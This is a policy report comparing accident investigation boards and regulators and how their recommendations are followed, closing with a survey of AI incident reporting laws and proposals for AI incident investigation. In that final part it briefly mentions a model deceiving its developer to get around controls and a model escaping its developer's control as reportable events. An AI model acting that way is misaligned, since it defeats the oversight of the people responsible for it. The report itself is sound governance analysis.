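The best argument for a multi-sector board is that much of an investigator's skill applies in any sector. Interviewing a frightened witness, building a reliable timeline and testing rival explanations are much the same work on a ship and in a factory. Vuorio and colleagues say that investigating across different kinds of transport depends on knowing how to investigate, whatever the accident. ICSI reproduces a list of arguments that ESReDA, a European association for safety and reliability research, drew up in 2005. The arguments for combined boards include shared specialists in fields such as metallurgy and human factors, common training, and enough size to withstand budget cuts.

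The DSB is large enough to have a team of methodologists, who advise its investigators and question their choice of methods, and to give each case a secretary whose job is to argue against the investigators' conclusions. A board with five investigators would struggle to staff either role. Many DSB investigators belong to a sector such as shipping, but they also work on cases outside it, partly so that colleagues learn from one another.

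Breadth also gives investigators enough practice. The French civil aviation investigation bureau expects anyone who directs a major investigation to have 10 to 12 years of practical experience, according to ICSI. It can train people to that level because it opened 139 investigations in 2014 and took part in 216 more that other countries led. An investigator who handled only serious industrial accidents in France, where there are seven a year, would get far less practice. ICSI suggests sharing investigators across Europe or investigating smaller incidents as well. In the Netherlands, the same organisation also gains experience by investigating ship and aircraft accidents.

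That solution has a limit, because only general skills transfer between sectors. An investigator who has worked on ten ship collisions will be good at finding out why a crew misunderstood an instruction. That skill would have helped at Shell Moerdijk, where staff had relied on a mistaken belief for decades, but the investigation also needed someone who knew how ethylbenzene behaves over a fresh catalyst.

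A multi-sector board can also examine a danger that is outside other organisations' remits. The DSB's 2023 report on industrial emissions covered Tata Steel, the Chemours chemical plant and an asphalt factory in Nijmegen. People near each site worried about what they had been breathing for years. A board for chemical accidents might have been able to investigate a leak at Chemours, but probably not whether permits for steel, chemicals and asphalt all took too little account of residents' health. The DSB also made a point of talking to the residents, which it had failed to do after parts of a Boeing 747's engine fell on the village of Meerssen in 2021.

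The DSB moved further from its usual work with its December 2021 report on software vulnerabilities. Two years earlier, the American company Citrix had announced a flaw in software that many organisations used to let employees log in from outside the office. Citrix had no permanent fix ready, and attackers soon used the flaw to break into networks. In January 2020 the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider switching the affected systems off.

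The DSB treated this much as it would a near miss in the air. It asked why the product had the flaw, why customers could not protect themselves and who had known which systems were exposed. One of its main findings was that many organisations with vulnerable systems received no direct warning, even when somebody had already identified them, because the national centre's legal task was to help central government and vital services such as energy and water, not other organisations. The DSB recommended that the government make sure all potential victims are warned, and asked software makers to take more responsibility for the safety of their products.

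No Dutch regulator was responsible for the whole chain from a foreign software company to a municipal office, so a regulator-led investigation would probably have covered only part of it. The DSB's broad mandate already allowed it to investigate software, so it needed no new law or organisation to start. But it still had to acquire the knowledge, and it completed at most three investigations into digital safety between 2019 and 2023, too few to build up much experience.

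### Where the knowledge runs thin

People in aviation and shipping told Schelfhout and colleagues that the DSB helps their sectors learn continuously, because its investigators come back every few months, notice when a risk is growing and build on their earlier reports. Interviewees in other sectors saw the DSB only occasionally. They wondered how much it could achieve by writing one report and leaving, and regretted that the expertise it had built up was lost afterwards.

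The DSB can reasonably defend not staying to advise a company on how to improve, because it might later have to investigate an accident that its own advice had failed to prevent. It could keep its knowledge of an industry without giving advice, for instance by returning regularly, but each return would take investigators away from other work.

These criticisms are about lasting authority rather than errors. Every outside interviewee praised the quality of the DSB's work. But because these interviews record how people regard the DSB, they can't show whether it missed something in an industrial investigation that a chemical specialist would have caught.

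One of the case studies comes closer to doing that. In October 2022 a fast ferry and a water taxi collided in the Schuitengat, a channel near the island of Terschelling, and four people died. The DSB had very few shipping investigators free, so it took part of the team from other sectors. The work then nearly stopped for a time while team members dealt with other cases. Someone from an organisation involved in the investigation trusted the findings, but had expected more maritime expertise and thought the recommendations were not concrete enough. This is one person's view of one report, but it matters because shipping is the DSB's busiest sector and should be the least likely to run short of investigators.

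The ESReDA list makes the same complaint in general form, warning that people without enough knowledge of a sector may focus on general issues and solutions. Investigators can easily recommend "improving communication" after any accident, but they need to know the channel to recommend changing a particular crossing procedure.

Delays also suggest a shortage of people. In four of the five years, the DSB's short investigations took longer on average than its major ones, although they required a fraction of the hours. In 2022 the average was 760 days for a short investigation and 595 for a major one. Many short cases must have spent much of that time waiting. Some of the delay came from international obligations and from third parties who were slow to send information, but an internal DSB memo attributed most of it to the DSB's own processes. The investigation at Meerssen took more than two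 years, partly because aviation investigators had too many cases and the team changed.

Several specialists left during the period, and their teams had gaps as a result. Schelfhout and colleagues found no long-term staffing plan for the expertise the DSB would need. The DSB can hire outside help, and spent about 12 percent of its budget on this and other external research costs. In 2023 it added eight posts, partly to depend less on hired experts and to keep more knowledge in the organisation. This seems sensible, because consultants take most of what they learn with them when they move to the next client.

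### Should an accident board investigate social safety?

In 2023 the DSB chose three themes for its future voluntary work: digital, ecological and social safety. Many of the people Schelfhout and colleagues interviewed had doubts, especially about social safety, which covers matters such as abuse and misconduct. They disagreed about what social safety should include. Staff had already argued over whether to investigate sexual misconduct at the television programme *The Voice of Holland*. Some thought the DSB could contribute usefully, while others thought the subject was too far from its expertise.

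Part of the difficulty is that DSB investigators rely on established techniques that work well for explaining what led to a particular event. One is AcciMap, a diagram that traces the causes of an accident from the equipment up to company management and government. Workplace intimidation that lasts for years has no obvious starting point, and an investigator skilled at examining wreckage may not know how to study it.

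The DSB was also one of many organisations working on these subjects. The Netherlands already had a government commissioner for sexual misconduct, and several research institutes study nature and the environment. By contrast, nobody else was going to explain why a reactor at Moerdijk burst. Interviewees feared that a weak report on an unfamiliar subject could damage the reputation that makes companies take the DSB seriously.

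Schelfhout and colleagues nevertheless support the wider ambition, because conventional accidents are far from the only serious danger to Dutch people. They advise the DSB to define the themes more clearly, recruit the necessary expertise and review the first investigations critically. By the end of 2024 the DSB was recruiting only two researchers for social and ecological safety.

In both the emissions and software investigations, several organisations each held part of the explanation, and the DSB could use its legal powers to put the parts together. This suggests that the DSB should choose subjects by whether it can add something in this way, rather than by whether they resemble traditional accident investigation. Where other bodies already have the access and expertise, the DSB has much less to add, and it would be using investigators whom shipping and industry also need.

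### What a specialist inspector already knows

HSE has the advantage of employing specialist inspectors in fields such as process safety, mechanical engineering, control systems and human factors. Operators of the largest major hazard sites must write a safety report explaining how they prevent major accidents, and update it at least every five years. HSE's specialists assess these reports and visit the sites, so when a plant explodes they may already know what the company promised, which weaknesses earlier inspectors found and how similar plants deal with the same danger.

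An outside board has to learn all this after the accident. It can request the regulator's files, but they will not show that the night shift usually ignores a certain alarm, or that every competitor replaced a certain valve years ago. The CSB can build up some of this knowledge because it repeatedly investigates the same kinds of hazard. The DSB handles only two or three industrial cases a year, so it must rely more on other people for it.

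Borrowing expertise is often the best solution. After a train hit a construction crane at Voorschoten in 2023, the DSB borrowed railway expertise from the transport inspectorate, an arrangement that becomes awkward if the inspectorate's own conduct is in question. The DSB has also commissioned TNO, a Dutch research institute, to examine the materials of broken masts on historic sailing ships. ICSI points out that the people who build or use a particular machine or process know it best, and that a board completely cut off from an industry would lose information and credibility there.

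Familiarity can also mislead experts. HSE's specialists knew fuel depots well and still underestimated what could happen at Buncefield. Shell's engineers knew their own reactor better than any inspector could. A newcomer who asks why everyone believes something may find a mistake that the experts share, but the newcomer needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad answer. A board can borrow most of its specialists, but it needs at least a few of its own in each dangerous industry it covers, if only to judge the others' advice.

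### Finland, Sweden and France

The other multi-sector boards show a similar pattern. Sweden's accident investigation authority began with aviation in 1978 and has covered serious accidents of every kind since 1990. Most of its regular work is still in transport, but it can send experienced investigators to unusual accidents, as it did after a roller coaster accident killed a passenger at Stockholm's Gröna Lund amusement park in 2023.

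Finland's Safety Investigation Authority has a small permanent staff and brings in outside experts case by case. Besides transport and other major accidents, it has investigated the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic and a 2024 data breach at the City of Helsinki's education division. Its range is about as broad as the DSB's, but it has far fewer employees. The model depends on having a good list of experts to call, and the agency presumably loses much of what they learn when they leave.

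Even Finland has a separate system for investigating road accidents. It dates from 1968 and insurers pay for it, according to ICSI. Road accidents are frequent enough to keep specialists busy, so their investigators have little need to cover other sectors.

France instead created a separate bureau for industrial accidents. Before it did, an ICSI discussion group of about 20 people from companies, trade unions, research institutes and a victims' federation met 15 times between 2014 and 2016. The group agreed that safety investigators and prosecutors should collect the first evidence together, and that European law should require the two kinds of investigation to cooperate. Its members disagreed strongly about a new bureau. Some wanted a permanent one like those for aviation and land transport, while others preferred a team of people from industry and research institutes who would normally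 do other jobs and could start within hours of an accident.

On 26 September 2019 a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant and a neighbouring warehouse in Rouen sent a huge cloud of smoke over the city. At the end of 2020 the French government set up a permanent bureau for industrial risks, the BEA-RI. Disasters alone would have given the bureau too few cases, and it solved this mainly by investigating less serious accidents and covering a wide range of industrial sites. One of its early cases, the March 2021 fire at a Strasbourg data centre belonging to the cloud company OVHcloud, was not a classic chemical disaster.

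The French bureau can therefore build up industrial knowledge from a steady run of cases, and its staff don't have to switch between ships and hospitals. It is closer to the regulator than the DSB is, because it belongs to the environment ministry, which also directs the inspectors of hazardous sites. It also could not have traced the Citrix flaw from the software company to the municipal office, because no industrial site had an accident.

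## Whose findings change practice?

An investigator's findings about petrol tanks or flour dust prevent accidents only if people at other plants act on them. The CSB and the DSB have to persuade those people. HSE can also order them to act, write the guidance its inspectors apply and propose new law. Each body can point to real changes, but their records of those changes differ so much that the published figures are easy to misread.

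### Persuasion and publicity

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Improve Its Recommendations Process* (2012) lists the methods that CSB staff credited with getting recommendations carried out: strong media coverage, board members arguing for a recommendation in person, keeping the issue in front of local people and Congress, and getting to know influential people in the organisation concerned. The NTSB had already found that dealing with recipients only by letter lost it a lot of time, and since 1990 it has publicised a "most wanted" list of the improvements likely to save the most lives.

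Public criticism can prompt a company to act after years of inaction. In August 2025 the CSB publicly criticised Didion Milling for taking no action on nine recommendations from the 2017 dust explosion. Coyle (2025) reported in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations* that by early September the company had told the CSB it had carried them out or intended to, and the CSB had upgraded all nine to an acceptable response. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* now lists two recommendations to Didion as closed. The method does not always work, as Yenkin-Majestic left the CSB's letters about the Columbus explosion unanswered.

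The DSB relies on the press and parliament in much the same way. Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid's *Opvolging aanbevelingen* (2024) reviewed the replies to the DSB's report on industrial emissions a year after publication. Five months later the House of Representatives debated that review. Tweede Kamer's *Publicatie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid "Opvolging aanbevelingen"* (2024) records that one member, Kostić of the Party for the Animals, tabled a motion asking the government to have permit authorities keep as close as possible to the strict end of the European range for emissions. The DSB cannot change a permit, but it had brought the subject to the attention of people who could press ministers to do so.

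The justice minister used to report to parliament on the follow-up to DSB recommendations. In December 2020 the minister, Grapperhaus, wrote that the DSB would do this itself from 2021, because the House had asked for it. The change was sensible, since many recommendations go to ministers and the government had been describing its own compliance.

### What HSE can do with a finding

HSE inspectors can serve an improvement notice on anyone they believe is breaking safety law, and must allow at least 21 days to comply. If an activity risks serious injury, they can serve a prohibition notice that stops it at once, even if it breaks no rule. The recipient of either notice can appeal to a tribunal. Ignoring a notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

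Guidance is slower but reaches more sites. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and what is practicable changes as people learn more. If an investigation shows that a cheap device would have prevented an explosion, HSE can recommend it in guidance without new legislation, and inspectors can start asking other companies why they have not fitted one. With a minister's consent, HSE can also approve a code of practice. A company prosecuted after ignoring the code must show that it met the legal requirement in some other way. If the law needs changing, HSE drafts regulations and consults on them, and the minister makes them.

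Buncefield led to changes by several of these routes. HSE served notices, inspected all 108 depots and changed its planning advice. It now objects to almost any normally occupied building within 150 metres of a large petrol depot. After the Maryhill explosion, Lord Gill called for buried metal gas pipes at other premises to be replaced, and HSE worked with gas suppliers on a programme to replace them.

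These examples are good evidence that HSE can spread a lesson well beyond the site of an accident. But the figures count visits and notices, and a visit to a depot does not show that its tanks would now stop filling in time. HSE also has no equivalent of the boards' acceptance rates, because it does not normally address findings to named recipients and grade their replies.

New rules also don't always last. After several fatal tower crane collapses, Britain required construction firms to register their cranes with HSE from 2010. It abolished the register in 2013, after a government-commissioned review recommended doing so.

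### What the Dutch 85 percent measures

In 2024 the DSB commissioned the consultancy Berenschot to find out what had happened to its recommendations. Berenschot, which reported in July, analysed 51 investigations from 2018 to 2022, using the DSB's reports and notes on recipients' replies, then studied 11 of them in more depth through interviews. It concluded that recipients had followed 85 percent of the recommendations at what it called the "instrumental" level.

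The definition behind this result is modest. Schelfhout and colleagues explain in their summary of the study that a recommendation reaches this level when its content appears in what the receiving organisation writes and says. A ministry that promises in a letter to revise a rule could therefore count as a success before it has revised anything. Berenschot explored deeper changes, such as a difference in how people work, only in the 11 case studies and did not quantify them.

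The case studies are probably the more useful half of the work. Recommendations had more effect when the DSB had involved the recipients during the investigation and understood the circumstances they worked in. The type of investigation and the number of recommendations did not affect the 85 percent. Berenschot advised the DSB to build a relationship with likely recipients from the start, consider showing them draft recommendations, and keep talking to them afterwards.

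An earlier study, *Reacties op de aanbevelingen van onderzoek naar 18 transportongevallen en themastudies*, found a similar figure. Recipients had at least partly followed 88 percent of the recommendations they answered, but around a fifth of recipients had not answered at all. Public authorities replied more often than companies and other private bodies, and more often on time, yet they carried out fewer of the recommendations, so a prompt reply is a poor guide to whether a recommendation will be followed. One likely reason for the lower rate is that a shipping company can change a procedure by itself, while a ministry may need money and the support of other ministries and parliament.

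Berenschot also had to rely partly on the DSB's own six-month follow-up, which the DSB's board members and investigators have a low opinion of. The Institute for Government counts 23 follow-up reports in 2023. DSB staff told Schelfhout and colleagues that assessing recipients' letters was a formal procedure, a "paper exercise", and gave them only a limited view of whether anything had really changed. Six months is too short to see an effect on safety, and it may be too short to see even a first step towards a change in the law.

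The letters can also understate what a recipient has done. One organisation told the DSB that it did not recognise itself in the follow-up note. When the two met, the DSB found that the organisation had done more than its letter conveyed and revised its judgement.

Recipients of the DSB's recommendations complained that it stops engaging with them once it has reported. One compared its style to throwing a stick into a henhouse and running away, and wanted to know what the DSB had meant by its conclusions and whether the organisation was now on the right track. Another suggested an annual meeting to keep managers alert. The DSB has so far turned down such requests because it does not see guiding recipients in carrying out its recommendations as its role, and because it wants to remain free to investigate the same subject again.

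These are good reasons not to approve plans, but weak ones for refusing to explain a recommendation. The DSB has become more willing to talk before publication. Since 2019 its board members have normally discussed possible recommendations with the organisations concerned near the end of an investigation. After the Voorschoten train accident, investigators also asked train drivers whether the ideas would work. Staff still described the drafting of recommendations as "chaotic" at times, and outsiders had the impression that the DSB left it until last, after putting most of its effort into establishing the facts.

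For railways, the transport inspectorate (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport), rather than the DSB, reports each year on what recipients have done about the DSB's recommendations. In *Monitoring uitvoering aanbevelingen Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid* (2025), it was still following up on a 2016 accident at a level crossing in Dalfsen. An inspectorate can keep this up for years without compromising the DSB. But it is less well placed to judge its own ministry, and the report also covers the state secretary for infrastructure's response to the Voorschoten recommendations.

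### What the CSB means by "closed"

In September 2026 the CSB listed 1,059 recommendations made since it began work. It had closed 932 of them (88 percent), and 127 were still open.

The CSB describes a recommendation as closed when it has evidence of appropriate action, but its categories for closure are broader. CSB staff assess the recipient's reply and the board votes on a status. The board may close a recommendation because the recipient followed it, exceeded it, or did something else that works. It also closes recommendations that it has reconsidered or replaced, and those that no longer apply, for instance because the company never rebuilt the plant. It closes others because the recipient refused or never answered and the board sees no point in arguing further.

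The January 2017 version of the CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* shows that the board had issued 788 recommendations and closed 599. Recipients had acted acceptably on 523, which is 87 percent of the closed recommendations but only 66 percent of all issued. Of the other 76 closed recommendations, 44 no longer applied, recipients had refused or not responded to 23, and the board had reconsidered or replaced nine.

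Recommendations closed more recently seem less likely to have been implemented. CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) counts 45 of the 156 recommendations that the board closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2019, or 29 percent, as not implemented. The overall closure rate rose from 63 percent at the end of 2010 to 88 percent in 2026. Some of that rise must come from the board closing old recommendations that had become irrelevant or hopeless.

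An open recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the recipient refused, either. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that 218 CSB recommendations were open at the end of 2010, and the board had marked only four of them as unacceptable. In 152 cases, either the board was waiting for a proper reply or the recipient was waiting for the board to assess one. The board had four employees following up on all 218. In a sample of 41, they had gone more than six months without following up on 31.

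For years the CSB also did not check whether recipients kept their promises after it closed a file, as the EPA Office of Inspector General pointed out in *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007). The CSB has since surveyed recipients three times. Federal paperwork rules effectively limited the 2020 survey to nine questionnaires, which covered 22 recommendations. Eight recipients replied about 18 of them and reported that 15 were still in effect. Chevron, which had received the other four, declined to take part.

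The CSB concludes from this that its recommendations generally last. Eight organisations' accounts of their own conduct are limited evidence for that, but the CSB also confirmed separately that the changes to regulations and industry standards from the same period were still in place. It adds that the survey cannot measure the effect on safety, which would require better data on accidents.

### Who has to act

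How hard a recommendation is to carry out depends heavily on who receives it. *How Could CSB Investigation Reports Be Improved?* (Jensen, 2013) examines CSB reports from 1998 to 2011 and breaks down the recipients for those published up to 2002. Those earlier reports contained about ten recommendations each, and companies, associations and public authorities received them in a ratio of roughly 7:2:1. The first report, on an explosion at the Sierra Chemical explosives plant in Nevada, was typical, with ten recommendations to the company on matters such as training and written procedures, two to a trade association, and three to the state safety regulator and the Department of Defense.

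The mix of recipients looks very different among the recommendations closed between 2015 and 2019. Of those, 36 percent had gone to companies and their plants, and 37 percent to federal, state and local government. Closed recommendations are not a representative sample of all recommendations, so this does not prove that the CSB changed its approach. But a board that began directing more recommendations to regulators and fewer to companies would expect more refusals and longer delays, even if its investigations were just as good.

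The CSB's deadline is unrealistic for some of these requests. Its rules call for action within three to five years at most. An OSHA representative told the inspector general's auditors that a new standard could take ten years of research and another two and a half from proposal to final rule. A recommendation for an OSHA standard, such as the one on combustible dust, could therefore be seven years overdue even if OSHA worked at its usual pace.

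Companies also complained about how the CSB wrote its recommendations. The inspector general's auditors sent questions to 79 recipients with open recommendations, and 34 replied. Three-quarters of those thought the recommendations would make similar plants safer, but nearly 60 percent had played no part in drafting the ones addressed to them. Berenschot's case studies suggest that leaving recipients out of the drafting was a mistake.

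### Why the records do not share a scale

| | DSB | CSB | HSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available figure | 85% of recommendations from 2018–2022 | 932 of 1,059 recommendations closed | No overall rate; counts of notices, visits and prosecutions |
| What counts | The recipient writes or speaks in line with the recommendation | The board votes to stop pursuing it, usually after acceptable action | HSE takes an action |
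| Main evidence | Recipients' replies and the DSB's notes on them | Documents from the recipient | Inspectors' records |
| Main weakness | Promises can count | Refusals and abandoned requests can count | An action by HSE may not change much |

The first row's figures, 88 percent for the CSB and 85 percent for the DSB, don't show that the CSB does slightly better, because the two are defined differently. The DSB figure includes promises that the CSB would still list as open, and the CSB figure includes refusals that Berenschot would hardly count as successes. Matching the definitions would not make the figures comparable, because the requests also differ. Many of the DSB's recommendations go to ministries, while many of the CSB's went to a company that had just lost a plant. HSE's notices leave the recipient little choice, so a high compliance rate would reflect the law more than the quality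 of the investigation.

For a fair comparison, researchers would start from a particular hazard, such as a tank that overfills because its alarm fails, and count how often it led to an accident or near miss before and after the investigation, allowing for the number of tanks in use. They would also visit a random sample of sites that had received no recommendation or notice to check whether the safeguard was there and working. Comparing these with similar sites in a country that had no such investigation would help separate the investigator's influence from changes the industry was making anyway.

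Accidents on historic Dutch sailing ships illustrate what such a test can reveal. In August 2016 a mast broke on the *Amicitia* at Harlingen and killed three passengers. The DSB investigated and made recommendations. In 2022 a boom broke on another ship and killed a 12-year-old girl. That accident and another the same year led the DSB to investigate the fleet's safety again. Falling timber was still killing passengers six years later, whatever the recipients had written in reply to the first report. But a fleet of a few hundred old ships has so few fatal accidents that one more or less could be chance, so a researcher would also want to inspect the masts.

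The data for this kind of study are improving. The Dutch database of failed safety barriers, built from the Labour Inspectorate's files, could already show whether a particular failure has become less common. The CSB used to learn of many accidents from press reports that were often inaccurate, but companies must now report serious releases within eight hours. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* gives a total of 46 reports in the three months to November 2025, a record. Some of that increase may have come from more companies knowing about the rule, so the numbers won't provide a reliable baseline for some years.

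### The power to compel and the freedom to ask

Someone who cares only about making plants safer has good reason to prefer a regulator. HSE can order the manufacturer of a faulty switch to contact its customers, as it did after Buncefield. The CSB can only write to the manufacturer with a recommendation, and even a very respected board's recommendation is easier to postpone than a notice with a deadline. HSE can also send inspectors to see whether the customers have fixed the switch, while both boards have to rely on letters about the equipment.

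But HSE can serve notices only on those who have duties under the law, and an improvement notice needs a breach. Neither kind of notice helps when the fault lies in the rules or in how the regulator has enforced them. The Senate committee behind the CSB's founding law, quoted by the EPA Office of Inspector General, thought that agencies that both regulate and investigate tend to treat violations of existing rules as the cause of an accident and overlook almost everything else. If a regulator overlooks a gap in its own rules, it will not use its powers to close it.

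After Texas City the CSB asked OSHA to inspect refineries under a national programme, and OSHA started one in June 2007, about three months after the report. OSHA might have done so anyway, since the explosion had embarrassed it too. But it seems very unlikely that OSHA would have published a finding that it had neglected refineries for ten years and recommended a change. OSHA could also meet the request with its existing powers. The combustible dust standard required years of rule-making, and the CSB's authority was not enough to bring it about.

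The two advantages therefore apply to different problems. The power to compel matters more for a known fault at identifiable sites, where a board's recommendation is a poor substitute. When the regulator is part of the cause, an outside investigator may be the only one who will ask for the change, but somebody with legal power must still carry it out.

The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy was then responsible both for offshore safety and for encouraging oil production. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations, including that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) take over the department's safety role. The government accepted all of them, and HSE took over in 1991. Regulations made the following year barred companies from operating an offshore installation unless HSE had accepted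 their safety case, a documented argument that they had the major hazards under control.

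## Who investigates AI incidents now, and what has been proposed?

American companies must report serious chemical releases to the CSB, which can then send investigators to find out why they happened. Most AI law so far requires incident reports but doesn't make anyone responsible for finding the cause.

A report can't replace an investigation, because the company writes it within days and can include only what it already understands. After the explosion at Moerdijk, Shell could have reported at once that a reactor had burst, but not its old mistake about ethylbenzene, which its staff had not yet recognized.

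In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, dams and healthcare. They treat what the recipient does with a report as a separate design choice. The recipient may share the information with others, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action. Only an audit comes close to an investigation of causes. They also explain that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. They add that the practice of investigating and analysing AI incidents is still immature.

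Private databases of AI incidents fill some of the gap, but they depend mainly on press coverage. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) think the press reports only a small fraction of incidents.

### What companies must report

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Two American states have since adopted their own. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

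| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
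| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported, although a safety investigator would call it a near miss.

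The California report need only give the date, a short, plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand logs or question engineers. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and anonymises them. An engineer at another company may learn from it that a certain kind of failure has happened, but probably not why.

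New York's office, part of the state's banking and insurance regulator, can write rules for frontier developers and will publish yearly reports. The RAISE Act does not require the office to find out what caused an incident.

The European authorities have much stronger powers. After an incident involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. This is close to a British inspector's power to order people to leave the wreckage alone. The authority can demand documents and, under certain conditions, the source code. The AI Office can request information about a general-purpose model, test the model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. These authorities also enforce the Act, so any inquiry they open is a regulator-led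 investigation. Like HSE, they do not have to publish a full account of the cause.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### When the AI is driving a car

The most thorough public investigations of AI failures have come from a transport board, the US National Transportation Safety Board. It investigated a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

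The NTSB reported on the crash in November 2019, after reconstructing second by second what the software had done. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also made it wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

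The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Most of what another developer could learn from the crash is in the NTSB's report, and very little would have come out of the criminal case.

The NTSB has had less success getting companies to act. In May 2016 a Tesla driver using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises, died when the car drove under a truck in Williston, Florida. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, closed its inquiry in January 2017 after finding no defect. Eight months later the NTSB concluded that Tesla's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. It recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict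 such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were paying attention.

By February 2020 the other five carmakers had replied, but Tesla had not. In December 2023, after a long second investigation by the regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger controls on driver attention. The NTSB had identified the problem six years earlier but could not order a recall.

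The board can investigate these crashes because they happened on a road, so it would have no authority over an AI agent that broke into a company's computers. Other sector boards have the same limit. The CSB could presumably examine AI software that ran a refinery unit badly, but only if something leaked, burned or exploded. The DSB is the main exception among the bodies compared here, because its mandate isn't tied to a sector. It needed no new law to investigate the Citrix software flaw, and it would need none to investigate most AI incidents in the Netherlands.

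Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles authorised to drive themselves. Their investigations will be no-blame, like those of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to supply information. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

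However, the transport secretary will both appoint the inspectors and authorise the vehicles. If a vehicle crashes because officials approved it too readily, the inspectors will have to criticise the minister who appointed them. The rail branch has a similar relationship with the same department, which suggests the arrangement can work if inspectors are free to publish what they find.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

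The Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest equivalent to the CSB for digital incidents, lasted less than three years. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members, federal officials and security experts from private companies, reviewed major cyber incidents and made recommendations but did not regulate anyone.

The board published three reviews. The last, in April 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials in 2023. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months. Neither Microsoft nor the board could determine how the hackers had obtained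 the key.

That was an unusually blunt verdict on one of the government's largest suppliers. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It had no permanent team of investigators comparable to the CSB's. Some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors, though members with a conflict of interest were expected to step aside.

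In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked the protection that Congress has given the CSB. An executive order had created the board, and the Department of Homeland Security could dismiss its members without asking Congress.

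### Where the proposals would put the investigator

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed requiring companies to report certain incidents and letting their employees and the public report others voluntarily. An independent agency would investigate the significant ones, find their root causes and make safety recommendations. CSET took the idea from transport, where investigation boards supply evidence for safety measures. It contrasts this with healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

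The proposed agency would be a single-sector board if "AI" counts as a sector, but its cases could come from hospitals, banks and power grids. CSET's summary doesn't specify who would appoint its members or whether it could compel evidence, the two points on which the CSB and the Cyber Safety Review Board differed most.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that one agency handle both investigation and enforcement. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the system cannot help a user with no security expertise to find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims, whether or not anyone is harmed.

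The company would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, and would then investigate the cause with extensive access to the system and its documentation. Ortega notes that researchers cannot yet reliably explain a system's output by looking inside it, so investigators would rely mostly on testing how it behaves. After finding the cause, the agency could require every relevant company to change its safety and security procedures, including those that had not had an incident.

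Ortega justifies these powers by pointing to existing American practice. In aviation, however, the NTSB investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, and Congress deliberately separated the two. An agency that does both jobs is closer to HSE, or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Ortega's models.

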